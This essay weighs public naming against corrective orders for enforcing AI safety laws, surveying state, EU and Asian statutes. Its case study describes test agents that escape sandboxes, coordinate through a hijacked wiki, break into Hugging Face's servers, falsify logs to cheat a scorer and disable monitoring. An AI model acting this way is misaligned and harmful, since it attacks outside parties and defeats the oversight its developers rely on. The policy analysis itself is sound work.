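# Naming and shaming versus corrective orders as enforcement tools for AI developers

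## The two enforcement tools and the AI laws that provide them

When a company breaks a safety rule or causes a safety failure, a public authority can name and shame it or issue a corrective order. Naming and shaming means publishing the company's name and what it did, and leaving the consequences to customers, workers, investors and business partners. A corrective order requires the company to find the cause and fix it, and the authority then checks the fix. Regulators of factories, food, medicines and pollution have long used both tools. Governments now face the same choice over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The choice depends largely on which tool makes a second failure less likely and how each affects a company's willingness to report the first.

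### Naming, disclosure and orders to repair

A publicity sanction ("naming" for short) is an official act that publishes a named firm's violation or poor performance so that others will react to it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency, does this when it issues a press release condemning an employer for its violations. *Regulatory Shaming* (Yadin, 2019) defines the practice as an agency deliberately publishing a company's misbehavior, for a regulatory purpose, to give the public a negative view of the company. A court clerk who files a judgment naming a company is therefore not shaming it, because the clerk has no such intent. Agencies can also shame companies for conduct that breaks no law. One of Yadin's examples is a list, published by the US Food and Drug Administration, of drug companies that were acting to keep generic competitors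 off the market. To order a firm to fix a problem, an authority usually has to cite a legal duty, and few such duties exist yet for AI.

A disclosure rule requires all firms in a class to publish the same information, good or bad. The standard example is yearly pollution figures, which clean and dirty factories both report, leaving readers to compare them. The line between disclosure and naming is not always clear. One US securities rule makes companies publish the ratio of their chief executive's pay to their median employee's. Yadin treats this rule as shaming, but it fits better under disclosure because every covered company has to publish the figure, whether or not it is embarrassing. Ratings are harder to classify. The US health department gives nursing homes one to five stars, which is information about all of them, but a one-star rating probably affects the home that receives it much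 as a hostile press release would.

A corrective order is a binding instruction to a firm to fix a fault and its cause by a set date and prove to the regulator that it has done so. An inspector who finds an unguarded press might order the factory to fit a guard by the end of the month and send photographs. If the guard was missing because nobody inspects machines after maintenance, a good order also requires those inspections. Similarly, if a prompt draws dangerous instructions out of an AI model, a good order requires the developer to block that prompt and repair the testing process that missed it. A firm can also agree to the terms of an order, usually to end an investigation. This is called a consent order, and the regulator can enforce it if the firm breaks it.

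Many enforcement tools combine elements of both. A regulator that publishes a corrective order also names the firm. In its warning letters, which it publishes, the FDA names a firm, lists violations and asks for correction, but the letters are not binding orders. Their force comes from the publicity and from what the agency might do next. Fines, which most of the new AI laws rely on, belong in neither category. They make violations more expensive but leave the company to decide whether to repair anything.

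### Specific and general deterrence

Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the firm that received it, and general deterrence is its effect on other firms that learn of it. Suppose a regulator publicly names a developer for releasing a model without the tests it had promised. Specific deterrence occurs if that developer runs the tests next time, and general deterrence occurs if a rival reads the news and hires more testers. One can occur without the other, as when the rival responds but the named developer waits for the story to pass and changes nothing.

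A repeat failure is a further safety failure by the same developer from the same or a closely related cause. Preventing one depends mainly on specific deterrence, which is a sanction's effect on the firm that receives it, so evidence that a sanction improved conduct across an industry is not enough to show that it prevents repeat failures. The word "deterrence" is slightly misleading because the effect does not require fear. A company that replaces a faulty testing process under an order is less likely to fail the same way again, even if its managers resent the order and expect no further penalty. Naming does not directly change the process, so it works on the named firm only if managers expect to lose something, look for the cause of the failure and find it.

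General deterrence still deserves some weight. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they use similar methods, so a failure at one may also happen at another.

### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the states have moved first. *California SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

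A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The document has to describe, among other things:

- how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk
- how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
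- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

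The state thus judges each company largely against a standard that the company wrote. The company can also change that standard, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check the claims.

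Under the act, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. The act sets no penalty for a safety failure itself, so the state cannot seek one if a company did everything its framework promised and its model still caused harm. It also sets no fine for smaller developers, those above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold, though they must still publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical incidents.

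The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, or unauthorized access to its weights, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's servers, as several did in 2026, may well meet none of these criteria.

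SB 53 does not expressly empower any agency to order a repair. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them to other parts of government. The act provides for injunctions only to protect employees who suffer retaliation for raising safety concerns. However, it preserves remedies under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 53 is arguably one. This would require a lawsuit in which the developer would surely contest that reading of the law, so it differs greatly from an inspector's power to set a repair date.

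Provisions for official naming are almost as limited. The Office of Emergency Services must anonymize its annual report on incidents, so a company's name would normally become public through a penalty suit, which the Attorney General can announce.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same duty to publish and follow a framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher cap is the statute's clearest response to repetition, but it is blunt because a "subsequent" violation need not share a cause with the first. For example,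 a late incident report following a misleading statement would count.

The act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services with some tools of its own. Large developers must file a statement of their identity, ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. This somewhat resembles a corrective order because the charge grows until the company fixes the fault, but it covers only faults in filing. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which exposes any that have not. More important for naming and shaming, it can consider new rules on publishing information after a critical safety incident. Depending on how the office wrote them, those rules could bring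 the act close to a publicity sanction.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Registration with the state begins in January 2027. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency duties. The auditor must describe any material departures and recommend improvements, and may not have a financial interest in the company. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

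The audit requirement is a disclosure rule, since it applies to every large developer regardless of its record. An audit could produce much of the content of a corrective order, including a diagnosis and a list of repairs, but the act does not require developers to carry out the auditor's recommendations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the act has the same penalty caps as New York's and that only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, as the Senate passed it, makes failure to obtain an audit a violation alongside the familiar ones, but gives no official an express power to order a company to fix its safety practices.

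Private parties cannot easily fill the gap. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California has no express bar, but only its Attorney General can sue for penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation. New York's Attorney General can also use a general power outside the RAISE Act to seek a court order against a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law. The act does not remove this power, so a developer that kept violating the act might face an injunction. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a federal review process for new frontier models, but the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the process as voluntary.

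### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to providing a corrective order. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider take measures to comply with its general duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure faces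 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended other parts of the AI Act, did not change the wording of either article.

The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting anything. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, which is a form of consent order. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a formal finding against them by offering to change their behavior.

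The procedural rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), entered into force only on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Two of the provisions bear on repeat failures. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective or the provider breaks its binding commitments. When it evaluates a model, the Commission can also demand access to the weights and source code, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. That access could let it test a repair instead of relying on the developer's word.

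The European Commission also gave itself the power to act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the act, but there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

Enforcement began in August 2026 for newer models. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, published before enforcement began. The text makes little use of naming. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions publishing a provider's name, although a recall would be hard to keep secret.

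### South Korea and Japan

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, operators of systems whose training exceeded a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. If the Ministry of Science and ICT finds a violation, Article 40 lets it order the company to stop or correct it. The act sets a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, for disobeying the order, but none for the safety breach itself. The same maximum applies to companies that fail to tell users they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and to foreign companies that fail to appoint a required local representative. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Korean officials therefore have a clear power to order corrections, but the fine for refusing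 would be trivial for a large foreign developer.

Of the six laws, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies most on reputation. It has no fines or binding orders. Article 16 directs the government to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to respond with guidance, advice and information. Businesses have a general duty to cooperate but face no penalty if they don't. The government presented the act as allowing it to publish the names of businesses in serious cases, although the text contains no separate procedure for doing so.

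| Law | In force | Main targets | Naming | Power to order a fix | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | No express power; a penalty suit is public | None express; possible court injunction under other law | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same thresholds | Public list of filers; possible rules on publication after incidents | None express; possible court injunction under other law | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
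| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Same thresholds | Public audit reports for all large developers | None express; auditors' recommendations are not binding | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement from August 2026; August 2027 for older models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Not mentioned in Articles 93 and 101 | Yes, including restriction, withdrawal and recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
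| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026, with a grace period on fines | AI businesses; safety duties above a computing threshold | Not a main tool | Yes, orders to stop or correct a violation | 30 million won |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Businesses that develop or use AI | Available in serious cases, on the government's account | No, guidance and advice only | None |

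## AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI had found part of the problem before the break-in and tried to fix it, but the fix failed within days. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California eventually sued under older laws.

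### The Hugging Face break-in

While OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find information that would help them cheat. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the test would measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, taking many actions in sequence on a computer without a person directing each step. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

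The warning signs began weeks earlier, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. By May 26, agents in training runs had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this at about the same time and also saw an agent using an improvised message board. Responders traced a monitoring tool's June 27 alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert, on July 5, led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The leaders handling that alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but agents had reached the internet again by July 8.

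Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the live systems that Hugging Face runs for its users and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on July 16, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, and on July 20 the company connected its models to the break-in. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

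The victim detected the failure and published first, and the developer learned that its own models were responsible only a week after the intrusion ended. When OpenAI (2026) first announced its involvement, it did not mention the May sighting or the June alert. It gave a fuller account in August. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have triggered a response sooner.

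### The German wiki and the other developers

On September 4, Reuters reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, and that the edits went undetected until late August.

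On July 28, OpenAI said its review had so far found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. That may still be true, since defacing a wiki is less serious than entering a company's live systems. But a week after OpenAI's first announcement, the review had still missed a two-month incident on a public website. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had also disclosed on July 20 that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

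Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. It judged the models' behavior misaligned, or contrary to what their developer intended, because they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

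KQED warned in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose, and Meta and Google later disclosed incidents. The companies' records are hard to compare because outsiders don't know how thoroughly each company searched its logs. A developer that disclosed four incidents may have worse safeguards than a developer that disclosed one, or it may have searched its logs more thoroughly.

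### Below California's reporting threshold

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the harm fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Mission Local found that the German wiki incident and the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models also fell outside the law.

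The closest fit in the law is the clause on models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring. Wijk and colleagues evaluated activity logs and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though always on a small scale. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exemption covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A prosecutor could argue that the clause applied, but it would be difficult, because the deception seems to have been aimed at the test's automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and the state would have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

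Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." No one was required to report what had happened, so the public learned about it from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI had invited in.

### State and federal inquiries

The states turned to their general powers. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, misleadingly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had run that model only internally and never intended to release it, although GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part, was not confined to research.

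California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The federal response was weaker. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", in Mission Local's words. The White House later organized an agreement in which major AI companies promised to develop the technology responsibly, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that it is not binding. Neither step led to a corrective order.

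### The California lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers deceptive practices, by assuring the public that it tested models under strict control when it did not. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a hazard to the community that a court can order the responsible party to remove. The title page cites the statutes behind these two claims but not SB 53.

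Bonta is asking the court to stop the unlawful practices, restore money that people and organizations lost because of them, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). NPR and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, describe the money sought as damages, but the complaint's title lists only penalties and equitable relief, which includes returning money to those who lost it.

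The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 cases as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled.

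The requests for an injunction and for "abatement", or removal of the nuisance, matter more for preventing a repeat. Either one would work as a corrective order if the court specified what OpenAI had to change and how to prove the change. The complaint's title does not mention an outside monitor, though a court could attach one to such an order. The state sued four months after the break-in, and any order will take more time because OpenAI can first contest both the facts and the legal theory.

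The suit also named OpenAI publicly at once. Bonta held a press conference and announced the case in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He blamed the break-in on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. These remain allegations, but customers and investors can react to them long before a judge rules. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support the claim that other labs had identified the problem, but they do not excuse OpenAI if it ignored its own alerts.

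California and OpenAI also disagree about what the company knew and when. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has claimed that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came first, on July 19, and talking to Hugging Face then confirmed the connection. California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

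### The 2025 agreement

OpenAI had already made binding safety commitments to California. When it restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, California attorney general Rob Bonta was one of the officials who had to approve the change. He did so after signing an agreement that required OpenAI to make security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This account comes from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, which summarized Politico's reporting in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

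The agreement resembles a consent order because OpenAI accepted binding terms. However, it was a condition of the restructuring and not a response to a particular failure, so it contained no diagnosis of a fault and no repair to check. Requiring a committee to review models also has limits, because the committee can examine a model carefully and still not know that another team is testing it without proper monitoring. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review after the break-in, but OpenAI's account does not show the committee intervening in May or June, when doing so could have prevented a break-in.

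### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI let the METR and Redwood researchers work on its premises for six days in all, spread over three visits. It gave them more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done and "thought", in the form of written reasoning. The access was unusually generous, but OpenAI chose what they could investigate. Wijk and colleagues list the main restrictions:

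- The period ran from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.

The researchers took no payment, though they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

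Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did in July, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and advise on improvements. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, which is a different role from that of a regulator deciding whether a repair is good enough.

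### The repairs so far

OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym test and withdrew the research model that had led the attack. Hugging Face had replaced some of the stolen login credentials during its own response. By late August, OpenAI had announced broader changes, some complete and others still in progress:

- stronger isolation of test environments and tighter limits on internet access
- automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior
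- clearer rules on who can stop a test, with staff expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm
- training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. These measures go well beyond the patches of early July because they address the model's behavior and the company's response to alarms as well as the software flaws. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with this incident in mind and the next failure may look different.

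There is already reason to doubt OpenAI's repairs. In early October, the company reported that agents deployed inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this disclosure in the lawsuit, according to Boone. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. No regulator has approved OpenAI's repairs, and the company could loosen most of them if they slowed its research too much.

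Anthropic's diagnosis suggests that both the setup and the model's behavior need repair. Correcting the setup error would close the unintended internet connection, but it would not stop a model from attacking a real system that it had mistaken for a simulation.

### Which events were repeat failures?

The clearest repeat failure happened at OpenAI between July 5 and July 8. The company had discovered and responded to an earlier escape by agents from their restrictions, but agents then escaped again from the same testing setup. OpenAI stresses that they used a separate, previously unknown flaw the second time, and the early July repair did close the routes it was meant to close. The second escape still counts as a repeat because its causes were closely related to those of the first. The agents were still trying to cheat on impossible tasks, and OpenAI was still running them without the monitoring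 that would have caught them.

The Hugging Face break-in happened before any official had named OpenAI or given it an order, so it is not evidence against either tool. It does show that an order would have to do more than require the company to close the known flaw by a set date, because OpenAI would have met that requirement on July 7 and still been in trouble again the next day. An order to keep the tests off until OpenAI had found out why agents were leaving the test environment might have prevented the break-in.

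The agents' activity on the German wiki seems closely related to their later behavior, but it began before the July repair and went undetected until late August, so OpenAI could not have learned from it before then. The incident is evidence of poor detection, but it provides little evidence of how the company behaves once it knows about a failure.

Anthropic's four incidents share a cause, so the later ones count as repeats under the definition used here. The repeats would reflect badly on Anthropic's response only if some occurred after its staff had learned of the first incident. The same condition applies to Gemini's three break-ins. Similar failures at different companies do not count as repeats, though they suggest that each developer could have learned from the others. METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments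 or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The largest gap in the record concerns the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to California. That is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found, according to NPR. Some may be minor, and many may have occurred in the same few weeks of testing. Any that occurred after the August repairs, from a similar cause, would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI had failed to fix the problem. California alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide the details needed to determine whether any did.

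## The case for naming developers publicly

David Michaels ran OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, from 2009 to January 2017. Michaels (2018) told Congress in *A More Effective and Collaborative OSHA* that the agency and its state partners had enough inspectors to visit each of the 8 million workplaces they were responsible for once every 159 years. He therefore looked for ways to influence employers that no inspector would reach. OSHA already issued press releases about cases with penalties above $70,000, and he lowered the threshold to $40,000. He called this approach "regulation by shaming".

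Applied to AI, the strongest argument for naming has four premises:

- Publishing a violation costs the government very little.
- Someone the developer depends on will see the announcement and care.
- The loss a developer expects from publicity is larger than the cost of preventing the failure.
- Other developers will learn from the case without an inspection of their own.

If all four claims hold, a regulator with a small staff and weak powers can make a whole industry safer by publishing the facts about its worst performers. Evidence could confirm or refute all four, but whether a government may fairly punish a company before proving its case is a moral and legal question.

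Yadin adds the democratic argument that naming lets workers, customers and neighbors decide for themselves whether a company's conduct is acceptable and what to do about it. The agency starts the process but doesn't coerce anyone. She also considers naming gentler than prosecution, partly because corporations don't have feelings.

The argument suits the American AI laws well because their fines are small. California's maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. The argument suits the EU less well, since fines there rise with revenue and the European Commission can ask developers to fix problems. Michaels's own reason is also somewhat weaker for AI, because he needed to reach millions of employers, whereas an AI regulator could assign a team to each frontier developer if it had the powers and the experts.

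### Cheap publication and punishment before proof

A press release or web post costs almost nothing, as Yadin points out, while a fine or prosecution can require an investigation, hearings and years in court. An agency can also comment on conduct outside a statute's scope, such as the 2026 break-ins under SB 53. With a mandate, an agency could have published its own account of the break-ins within weeks, long before California sued OpenAI.

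But publication takes few resources partly because it skips the steps that protect the accused. Gellhorn's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973) surveyed federal practice and concluded that publicity penalized companies without clear standards or safeguards. A 2020 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same complaint about OSHA, whose press releases often presented allegations as findings. One release accused an employer of "blatant disregard" of the rules over paperwork violations, and years later a court dismissed every charge. Some releases also blamed a violation for a particular injury. Employers could not contest that claim because courts in OSHA cases never rule on whether a violation caused an injury.

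Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who supports the releases, answers that their purpose is to prevent violations by others, not to add to the punishment. But an employer that did nothing wrong still bears the loss, whatever the agency intended.

Mistakes are also hard to reverse. In November 1959, just before Thanksgiving, US cabinet secretary Arthur Flemming urged the public not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon because they might contain a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. He would not say other cranberries were safe. Nearly the whole national crop went unsold, although the government later cleared 99% of it. Congress paid the growers about $9 million. Gellhorn thinks seizing the suspect fruit or seeking an injunction would have been better.

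The usual remedy is a set of rules for publicity. ACUS's *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, asks agencies to:

- stick to accurate facts and avoid disparaging language
- say prominently when a claim is still an allegation
- give the company advance notice and time to prepare a response, where practicable
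- name companies under investigation only in limited circumstances, such as an urgent danger to the public
- correct errors in the same way that they published the original statement.

These rules address much of the objection, but Cortez found in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* that most agencies, unlike the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, had not adopted such standards. He also found that courts rarely agreed to review official publicity. He thinks the danger has grown since 1973 because agencies with tight budgets are tempted to use publicity instead of formal enforcement, readers easily misunderstand short social-media posts, and a share price can plunge on news of an investigation that has found nothing.

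A legislature that wanted regulators to name AI developers should therefore write the safeguards into the law. Notice and a right of reply would probably add days or weeks, so naming would still be much faster than a lawsuit. The regulator could also separate what it knows from what it suspects. It could safely have said that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face once OpenAI had accepted this. But it should wait for evidence before saying what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, which is still in dispute. Even OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until July 20, and a regulator that guessed earlier might have named the wrong company.

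### Who has to notice

Naming works only through other people's reactions. In Yadin's account, it succeeds only if the agency reaches the right audience, the audience agrees that the conduct was wrong and does something about it, and the company loses enough to change.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) describe a similar chain for targeted transparency, their term for disclosure rules that make companies publish specific facts to reduce a specific risk. They argue that people use such information only if they value it, can understand it and receive it when making a decision. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. The safety sheets that US employers must provide for hazardous chemicals do much worse, because they are highly technical and even a worker who understands one may be unable to change jobs or persuade the employer to use another chemical.

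For most people, a notice about a failed AI test would be more like the chemical sheet. To act on it, a chatbot user would have to understand what a test environment is, care about harm to a company they had never dealt with, and find a rival with a better record. Finding such a rival would have been difficult in 2026, when models from several leading developers broke into outside systems.

Supporters of naming can reply that its main audience is expert readers rather than ordinary users. A researcher with several job offers can read a technical account of an incident and choose another employer, and a bank's security team can read the same account and choose another supplier. AI companies compete for such researchers and customers, and they need the public's trust when legislators consider new rules. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, add that outside groups can explain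 complex information to everyone else, and that managers may act before the public reacts.

The same article says transparency is the wrong tool if experts have no agreed way to measure a risk, if nobody can explain the risk clearly, or if the agency cannot oversee the system. Weil and colleagues also suggest that binding standards may work better when the government wants companies to adopt a particular safety practice. Naming avoids part of the measurement problem, because an agency does not need a common scale to report that a company's model broke into someone's servers. But without one, readers cannot tell whether the named developer is less safe than its rivals or only more closely watched.

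### Losses that a regulator cannot control

The economic argument for naming developers is that publicity can make prevention worthwhile when a fine alone would not. A company that cares only about money will prevent a failure if the probability of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of prevention. Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $3 million and a regulator has a 10% chance of catching a violation. A $1 million fine gives an expected loss of only $100,000, so the developer saves money by doing nothing. If being named would cost it another $50 million in lost contracts and departing staff, the expected loss rises to $5.1 million and the monitoring is worth buying.

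The $50 million figure is hypothetical, and the argument depends on whether real losses come close to it. Supporters offer some suggestive anecdotes. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, the economist recalls that a chief executive told Michaels he did not care about OSHA's fines but dreaded a press release. Johnson also mentions that Starbucks dropped a supplier after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations.

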